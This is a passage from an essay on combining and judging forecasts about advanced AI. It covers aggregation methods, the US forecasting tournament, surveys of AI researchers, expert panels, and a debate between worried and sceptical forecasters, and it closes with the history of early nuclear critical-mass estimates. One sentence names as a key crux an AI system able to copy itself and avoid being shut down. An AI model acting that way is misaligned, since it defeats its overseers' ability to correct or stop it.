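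One careless forecaster can ruin the geometric mean of odds. If someone says 0%, the result is zero whatever the others say. The arithmetic mean can go wrong too, as a commenter on the same post showed with a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter described a case where the outlier is right. Nine people put the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence at 1 in 100 million because the sequence is long. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers can get both right.

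The median is the rule least affected by a few wild answers, because making an extreme forecast more extreme doesn't change it, but it relies on the middle of the group being sensible. It also improved accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest about long-range risks. According to a commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, the median and the average of log odds (equivalent to the geometric mean of odds) have consistently beaten the average of probabilities on yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

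The choice between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds hardly matters for middling probabilities, but it can matter a great deal for small ones. Forecasts of 20%, 30% and 50% have an arithmetic mean of 33% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 32%. Freitas Groff's lowest and highest starting values for the chance of human extinction from AGI are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Their arithmetic mean is 8%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.4%. These two estimates would justify very different levels of government spending on prevention.

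Dates cause similar trouble because they have a long tail of late answers. If five people answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2500, the mean is 2131, later than four of them expect. If the last person says "never", there is no mean. The median is 2040 in both cases, which explains its popularity in surveys. But someone planning for the whole range also needs to know how much probability the group gives to late dates, which a median doesn't show. Averaging everyone's probability of arrival by each year keeps this information.

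### The case for extremizing

It may seem odd to deliberately make a group more confident than its members. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, did it with the formula

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *p* is the combined probability. This is the same as raising the odds to the power *a*. With *a* = 2.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 73%, and with *a* = 1 nothing changes.

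Their first reason is that random errors pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best available probability is 90%, for example, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90. These errors don't pull the median towards 50% if they are equally likely in both directions.

The other reason, which also applies to the median, is that forecasters know they are missing information and sensibly move their answers towards 50% to allow for it. If different people are missing different things, the group has more information than any member and shouldn't hedge as much. Suppose an event has a starting probability of 50%, and two experts each find independent evidence against it that takes them to 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so together they divide the odds by nine, and the right answer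 is 10%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove more generally that when forecasts differ, no weighted average of them (except one that puts all the weight on a single forecast) is consistent with any set of information about the outcome, even if the individual forecasts are.

Baron and colleagues tested the formula on a year of geopolitical forecasts on 80 questions with two possible answers. For each question they split forecasters into self-rated experts and non-experts, then looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score.

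| Group and rule | Best *a* | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 17% |

The pattern fits both explanations. The median needed less correction than the mean, and forecasts from people who thought they knew more needed less correction than other people's. The gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose *a* using the same questions on which they measured the improvement. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived a similar one-parameter rule from a model of how experts estimate probabilities in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, and applied it to forecasts from more than 1,300 people. Their version averages log odds before extremizing, and Baron and colleagues report that it seemed to do slightly better than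 extremizing the mean.

### When extremizing goes wrong

Extremizing fails when the forecasters share the same evidence. If 50 people say 60% because they all read the same report, the group knows no more than any one of them, and the combined forecast should stay at 60%. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who each look at a developing situation once, at a random time. Whoever looks last knows everything the others know, so pooling the evidence adds nothing and there is no reason to extremize. Averaging log odds still beat averaging probabilities, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had looked later.

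Making the combined forecast more extreme also fails when the individual forecasters are overconfident. Baron and colleagues found some sets of forecasts for which the best value of *a* was below 1, which makes the combined forecast less extreme. Some uncertainty also remains after pooling because nobody has the missing information.

For an unprecedented technology, the most serious problem is knowing which way to push the forecast. The usual formula pushes it away from 50%, but *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that, more precisely, the push should be away from the prior probability, meaning the probability before anyone looked at the evidence. If the two experts had started from a prior of 10% instead of 50%, moving to 25% would mean that each had found evidence *for* the event, and their combined forecast should be 50%.

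The difference is large for the forecasts of 1%, 10% and 50%, which combine to 9%. If the prior was 50%, the combined forecast is below it, and extremizing lowers the forecast to 3%. If the prior was 1%, the combined forecast is above it, with odds about 10 times the prior odds. Raising that factor to the power 1.5 gives 33, and multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 33 gives a probability of 25%. So the same forecasts and exponent can produce 3% or 25%, depending on a prior that the forecasters may never have stated and may not share.

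### Giving better forecasters more weight

If some people are reliably more accurate, the average should give them more weight. In the US tournament described below, the statistical rule gave the most accurate forecaster in the ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of one of middling accuracy (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd prediction systems*). It also gave more weight to people who updated often, spent more time on the site and scored well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge.

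Pavel Atanasov, the lead researcher, wrote in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that a track record on about 20 questions was enough to improve the combined forecast. Self-ratings are less dependable. He found that people who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate, although Baron and colleagues got better scores in the tournament's first year when they weighted forecasts by self-ratings.

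Heavy weighting reduces the number of people whose errors can cancel. If one person in a crowd of 100 gets 16 times the weight of everyone else, errors cancel only as much as they would among 37 equally weighted people, even when all the errors are independent. The weighting improves the combined forecast only if the favoured person is much more accurate than the others.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on the risks of nuclear power and other hazards, developed a way to weight experts who have no public track record. Before asking the experts the real questions, an analyst asks them calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each quantity, experts give three values, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true value to fall below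 their 5% value, nine between their 5% and 50% values, nine between their 50% and 95% values, and one above their 95% value.

The method then calculates the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This probability is about 0.6 for an expert with two answers below the range, eight in each part of it and two above. It is about 0.0001 for an expert with five answers in each of the four places, whose ranges missed half the answers when they should have missed a tenth. Cooke multiplies this calibration score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that an expert can't do well by giving uselessly wide ones. The product is the expert's weight, except that experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

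The method depends on the calibration questions testing the same skill as the real ones. An engineer asking experts about valve failure can base calibration questions on measurements of similar valves. An analyst asking about the arrival of AGI could use questions about the cost of computer chips or next year's benchmark scores, but would have to guess whether people who do well on those also do well at forecasting AGI.

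### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule in 2017 that requires no track record. Each person answers a question and estimates what share of other people will give each answer. The rule selects whichever answer is more common than people predicted.

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is large and famous, and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most others to say yes. Suppose 65% answer yes, but the average prediction is 75%. "No" is then more popular than predicted, so the rule correctly selects it, whereas a majority vote would select "yes".

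This works because the people who know the truth also understand why others will miss it. Specialists inside an AI laboratory could be in that position. But a group with a mistaken theory can also know that most people reject it. If 10% of respondents hold such a view and respondents guess, on average, that 5% do, the rule will select it. Anyone can look up the capital of Pennsylvania, but there is no such check for a technology that doesn't exist yet, so we can't tell whether the rule has found hidden knowledge or a fringe view that is more common than people expected.

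### Letting people trade

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 30 cents, people usually read the price as a probability of 30%. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The money each trader bets takes the place of a weight on their forecast. Confident traders can bet more, and those who have been right before have more to bet.

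In the most common type of market, called a continuous double auction, traders buy from and sell to each other. If few people are interested in a question, there may be nobody to trade with and the price can go stale. Robin Hanson designed an alternative, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a computer program always offers to trade and moves the price after each purchase. In the version used in the US tournament, contracts paid $100 in play money. The price of "yes" was

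$100 × *e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*))

where *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold, and *b* sets how slowly the price moves. With *b* at 250, buying 100 "yes" shares moved the price from $50 to $59.87. Taking it to $70 would have cost about $12,800, more than the $10,000 that each trader started with, so no newcomer could set the price alone.

Market prices can misstate the probability of distant events. At 4% interest, $1 in 30 years is worth 31 cents today, so even someone certain that AGI will arrive by then should pay no more than 31 cents for a contract that pays $1 at that point. Traders who think the technology might kill everyone, or make money worthless, also have little reason to bet on it at any price.

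### The American forecasting tournament

The best evidence on these rules comes from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, funded it to get better political forecasts. Five university groups competed on 500 questions, such as whether a leader would stay in power, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

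The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania. It recruited thousands of volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, who took about two hours of tests and an hour of training before they started. After each season of about nine months, the project invited the top 2% of forecasters to work in elite teams and called them superforecasters. According to Penn Today, their combined forecasts beat those of the intelligence community by about 30%.

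The project also ran experiments on its volunteers. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports one by Atanasov and colleagues, in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned participants to trade in auction markets with play money or to state probabilities in a *prediction poll*, alone or in teams. The comparison did not include superforecasters.

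Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave better forecasters more weight and corrected the combined probability. Atanasov put the reduction in errors at 10–20%. The advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. The team polls also let teammates share information, which may explain some of their lead. Atanasov accepted that thousands of traders with real money might have done better.

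A later experiment suggests that the type of market mattered too. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one of the two market designs and gave them 147 questions. The market with an automatic trader was more accurate than the auction, especially on questions that attracted little trading. They then compared the automatic-trader market with team polls on 136 questions in the tournament's last season. The table gives their Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, rather than the usual 0 to 1.

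| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The gap between markets and polls was small enough to be chance. Superforecasters scored about 21% better than the ordinary teams despite being outnumbered three to one, a difference too large to put down to chance. Even a plain average of the superforecasters' answers beat the full statistical treatment of the ordinary teams' answers by 15%. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, but the superforecasters were better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The researchers did not assign superforecasters to markets or polls at random, so their market-poll comparison is weaker. A similar pattern appeared on DAGGRE, another forecasting system, where most of the value came from a few dozen of the thousands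 of participants, according to *Wanted*.

Markets and polls can also be used together. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls*, collected probabilities from people who were also trading. The combined probabilities were at least as accurate as the market prices, and using both was more accurate than using prices alone. The traders evidently had information that the prices did not reflect.

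### Rules that need a record

Most of these improvements depended on scored questions. The Good Judgment Project used the outcomes of earlier seasons to set its weights and its extremizing exponent, which was 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones. It could do this because half of its questions closed within 82 days. Forecasters of transformative technology can't collect even one result of that kind. Without the corrections, a prediction poll is just a simple average, which was less accurate than the prediction market.

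Researchers can take weights and exponents from questions that do resolve, but this may make the combined forecast worse. In Todd's comparison of forecasts about AI, superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. Weighting the two groups by their records in geopolitics would have made the combined forecast less accurate. Other researchers set weights by judgement, as Epoch AI did when it averaged several models of AI timelines, and readers then have to decide whether to trust that judgement.

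The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds can be calculated without the forecasters' track records, but someone still has to choose between them. Nobody can work out how many independent forecasters a panel on AGI is equivalent to, because that depends on the correlation between the panelists' errors, which nobody can measure before knowing the outcome. If 100 panelists agree, they may have reached the same answer from separate evidence, or they may have read the same things and be only as informative as three independent forecasters.

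## Surveys and panels on events decades away

Most published estimates of when advanced AI will arrive come from asking many people. Nobody can score their answers yet, so the researchers who run surveys and panels need other ways to encourage careful forecasts and check them.

### Asking AI researchers

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The first survey had 352 respondents, the second had 738 in 2022 and the third had 2,778 in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Her team looks for the addresses of everyone who has published in certain leading conferences and journals, and writes to those it finds. It used two of these venues at first and has used six since 2023. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, and 15% took part.

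The best-known question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents state a probability for each year on a list, while others are given probabilities and state a year for each. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the average curve, based on 1,714 answers, reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

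Most questions go to a random 5–50% of respondents. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, according to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, though some critics took the smaller numbers of answers to mean that people were skipping questions. Random assignment also makes the groups similar, so if two versions of a question get very different answers, the wording is almost certainly responsible.

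### Tasks and occupations

The survey asks another random group when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it has been much later every time.

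| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the 2023 figure for occupations comes from 774 answers, so a few unusual responses can't explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks within 45 years, but a median answer of 100 years for full automation of labour.

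Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and questions may explain part of it. The occupations version may make people think of hard cases. It first asks about particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and has respondents name a job that might be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a machine replacing a priest or a nursery teacher may give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

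Whatever the cause, many respondents can't have had a settled date in mind. AI Impacts pooled both questions in its reanalysis, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The pooling is one reason the range is so wide. Quoting that range seems fairer than quoting 2047 alone.

Changes over time are easier to interpret, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost the same. Between 2016 and 2024, the date for all tasks moved from 2061 to 2042, cutting the expected wait from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released. Someone who expects to move their date earlier next year should move it now, so repeated shifts in one direction suggest that researchers were slow to react, though three shifts are only weak evidence of this.

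The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. People have little practice with very small probabilities, and some may write 5% just to mean "unlikely".

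### The people who don't answer

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to Portfolio. After removing people invited by mistake, it had 1,580 respondents.

Low response rates are common in surveys of this size. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a rate of 4%. A low rate distorts the results only when the people who reply think differently from those who don't, for instance if people who consider the subject silly delete the invitation. This distortion is called *non-response bias*.

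At least one prominent researcher did decline because of his views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in 2023 after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

Grace's team tries to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague (in 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress"), paying respondents and sending many reminders. She says that only about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, which would be roughly 500 people in 2023. About half of that year's respondents gave a 5% or higher chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. If all 500 had answered with a lower figure, the share would fall from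 50% to about 43%, but many researchers would still be giving a substantial probability.

The calculation leaves out people who never opened the survey, some of whom may have recognised the organisers' names. Grace's best evidence about them is indirect. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%, so people who were already very worried can't have produced the headline figure on their own. Her team also compared the demographics of many non-respondents with those of respondents. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected the technology sooner. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's date earlier.

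Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to become AI researchers, a problem that would remain even if everyone responded to the survey.

These surveys are much better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends collecting them partly because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The survey refutes that claim even if the respondents are bad forecasters. However, it doesn't show that extinction is their main concern, and when O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question about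 this, only 3% named existential risk.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so a change in the average may partly reflect a change in who answered. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly. At its launch, the expert group included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions as the experts. The institute sends out new questions about once a month and plans to continue until 2028.

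The panel can therefore show whether individuals are changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked in its first set of questions, and again in April and May 2026, how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. It reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all 264, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

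The panel's AGI forecast is about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median is 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100. People may argue for years about whether a system meets the definition, and a vote would settle the question. But the panel is planned to run only until 2028, so someone would have to reconvene it, or a similar group, to hold the vote.

The institute's summary defines the event in two different ways. The main text sets the bar at a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, and includes a cost limit. A footnote instead requires beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is a higher bar, and doesn't mention cost. Panelists may have had different definitions in mind, which could explain some of their disagreement about the date.

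The same people also answer questions that will resolve soon. In the 2026 round, experts gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled human eight hours. Superforecasters gave even odds by 2028, and the public by 2037. As these questions resolve, the institute can check which groups of panelists were closer and see what those groups expect for later decades.

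### Vote shares and probabilities

For LEAP's first report, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each as the best match for reality. On average, experts expected 28% to choose slow progress and 23% to choose rapid progress. The institute first reported the 23% figure as a probability, then corrected this.

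A critic compared the mistake to misreading an election forecast. If the forecaster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could easily be 90%. Similarly, one panelist might be sure that AI progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to be impressed enough to call it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both would write 23%, though the first thinks rapid progress won't happen.

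One co-author initially defended the use of probabilities, as long as the report said the scenario was only the "best match". He argued that asking about the panel's later verdict makes it possible to reward accurate answers to a question that is otherwise too vague to resolve. The institute later changed the wording in both the report and its public summary. The correction was right because, although readers can still learn something from the 23%, they can't recover a probability from it without knowing how much each panelist expected the others to disagree.

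The same critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed fast progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stay near its 2025 level had no option that matched this view.

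The report's author replied that people with such a view could choose the slow scenario as the closest match. He also said that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened, which suggests that the panel disagreed about the present as well as the future. Everyone therefore had a valid answer, but calling eight-hour software jobs "slow" may still have influenced panelists' idea of normal progress. The institute could measure this effect by giving a random half of the panel a fourth, slower scenario and seeing how the other answers changed.

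### Scoring people against each other

*Reciprocal scoring* uses other people's forecasts in place of an outcome that isn't known yet. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used it the following year. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster studies the question and predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organiser rewards them for how close they came.

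Suppose the five members of one group give an event a 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 30% chance, so their median is 5%. In the other group, someone who predicted a median of 6% has a squared error of 0.0001, and someone who predicted 12% has one of 0.0049. The organiser can calculate these errors the same day, even if the event is a century away.

The method assumes that skilled people who work hard on the same evidence will end up near the best available answer. If so, the easiest way to predict their answers is to work hard on the evidence too. On questions whose outcomes became known, Karger and colleagues found that people rewarded for predicting others' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the outcome. That is encouraging, but those questions were about the near future, where the forecasters' judgement was probably better than it would be for events decades away.

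Reciprocal scoring can verify that someone understands what other informed people think, but it can't detect a mistake that both groups share, because everyone who makes the mistake scores well. It also discourages people from using private information, which the surprisingly popular rule is designed to pick up. An engineer who has seen an unpublished result and puts the event at 40% will score better by predicting 5% if the other group hasn't seen the result and is likely to say 5%. Organisers can preserve some of this information by also asking for each person's own probability, but they have no way to score that.

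### Delphi rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s to improve forecasts through anonymous discussion. Experts first answer alone. The organiser then shows them the group's answers and reasons, without names, and they answer again. After a few rounds, the organiser reports the final answers, usually with some measure of how much the experts still disagree. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague or to change one's mind without embarrassment.

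In late 2025, two research groups at MIT surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts considered 24 types of risk from AI and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so some events that met this threshold would be far less serious than the word "catastrophe" suggests.

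Delphi rounds can show which disagreements survive after people have read each other's reasons. But answers may also converge simply because people move towards the middle. Suppose three experts start at 5%, 10% and 50%, and in each later round they move halfway to the median. After two revisions they are at about 9%, 10% and 20%. The range has shrunk from 45 points to 11 without anyone learning anything new. The organiser has to read the explanations to find out whether a new argument moved people or they just followed the group.

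Experts in the MIT study chose a wide range of concerns when asked for their top three. The most common, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. This suggests that the procedure hadn't pushed everyone into agreement. It doesn't show who was right, but some of the forecasts can be checked fairly soon because the deadline is 2030. Older Delphi studies have already reached their deadlines, and their results belong with the record of long-range forecasts.

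### Conditional questions

Forecasters can't yet be scored on an event in 2100, but they can say what evidence before 2030 would change their minds. In a *conditional question*, they give the probability of the distant event if an earlier event happens, and again if it doesn't. People who disagree about the distant event can then look for a *crux*, an earlier event whose outcome would change their forecasts a lot.

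The Forecasting Research Institute gives the examples of a person worried about AI who has found an event that would reassure them, and a sceptic who has found a different event that would alarm them. Each thinks their event has a 20% chance of happening.

| | Chance of catastrophe now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

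The two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the current forecast. For the worried person, 20% of 6.2% plus 80% of 29.7% is 25%, as it should be. If the sum were 15%, at least one of the numbers would be wrong, and the forecaster would know it without waiting for 2100. Once it is clear whether the earlier event happened, other people can also check whether the forecaster changed their forecast by as much as they said they would.

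But nobody can check whether 6.2% was the right number. A forecaster could be perfectly consistent, revise exactly as promised and still be wrong throughout. The questions are also hard to answer when several events are related. A forecaster might say how they would react to each of five warning signs separately, but those answers don't show how they would react if all five appeared together, which may well happen.

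### The adversarial collaboration

In 2023 the institute used conditional questions to study why people disagree about AI risk. The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out what divides them. It had 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger. The worried participants were experts in the subject, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

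Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

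| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's final forecast was about 170 times the sceptics', and even the small change in forecasts was not all due to the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts during the project. Three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

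Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed that AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group.

The two groups disagreed about how long AI would then take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median date of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for even a very capable AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction,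 a large fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the worried group gave 40%.

The institute traced part of the dispute to different starting points, which resemble rival reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and drove others extinct, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans reached them. They were also more willing to rely on a many-step theoretical argument, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

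This difference showed up in the best crux the project found, which was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even that event was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects, which people often bring up in arguments about AI, were weak cruxes.

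One of the more informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is most likely because a trusted colleague's change of view would signal important new evidence. If so, the participants were planning to defer sensibly. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group may be slow to react to new evidence.

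The project was small, and the institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so their medians aren't estimates of what experts or superforecasters in general believe. Most of the crux questions will resolve by 2030, which will show which side forecast the near term better. But a good record before 2030 may not be much evidence of who is right about the risk by 2100, because the groups agree that very capable AI is likely to arrive this century and disagree about what happens after that.

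## Models based on known physics

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before they trusted a long theoretical argument. Nuclear physicists in 1940 had to rely on theory, because nobody had built an atomic bomb or even isolated the material for one. We now know which of their conclusions were right.

### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because the apparatus of the time used much more energy than it produced. Physicists could split a lithium nucleus by firing a proton at it, and each hit released far more energy than the proton had carried. But nuclei are tiny and repel protons, so nearly every proton missed.

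Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in *The Times* and thought of a process that Rutherford hadn't considered. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, then eight, without anyone supplying more. Szilard applied for a patent on this *chain reaction* in 1934, but he couldn't find a suitable element. On 21 December 1938 he suggested withdrawing the patent, which the British Admiralty was keeping secret. That same week two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, were writing up the experiment that revealed fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus.

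A theorist needs only one working method to show that something is possible, but has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet, to show that it is impossible. Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind, but he had not ruled out the others. Szilard had most of a working method, but he couldn't say when anyone would find the missing element, and he gave up at about the time someone found it.

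### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, asked whether a bomb could use pure uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Peierls had recently published a formula for the *critical mass*, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Reed (2025) writes in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* that Peierls had not put numbers into the formula because physicists knew the key quantities only roughly.

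A critical mass exists because neutrons escape. Fission produces them throughout a sphere, but they leave through its surface, and the volume grows faster than the surface as the sphere gets bigger. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated the size at which production and escape balance:

1. Each fission releases 2.3 neutrons on average.
2. Every collision with a nucleus causes fission, and each nucleus presents a target area, or *cross-section*, of 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns).
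3. At a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, there are about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimetre. A neutron therefore travels 1/(3.8 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) = 2.6 cm, on average, before hitting one.
4. Under these assumptions, Peierls's formula gives a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 cm.
5. A sphere of that radius has a mass of about 600 grams.

They also checked that the reaction would be fast enough. The number of neutrons would grow 2.7-fold every 4 billionths of a second, so the uranium would release much of its energy before it flew apart. In a design that slowed the neutrons down first, the same growth would take at least 25,000 times as long, and the bomb would explode with roughly the force of an ordinary explosive.

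The real critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 46 kg, 77 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, attributes the error to the cross-section, which they took to be 10 barns but is actually 1.2. An American measurement published in 1939 had implied about 0.4 barns, but Frisch and Peierls seem not to have noticed it.

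They also made an error in the other direction. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) points out that they ignored scattering, in which a neutron bounces off a nucleus without splitting it. Most collisions are of this kind, and they make it harder for neutrons to escape. With the modern cross-section and density but still no scattering, the rule in step 4 gives about 190 kg, four times too much.

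Later estimates were much closer to the real value:

| Estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|
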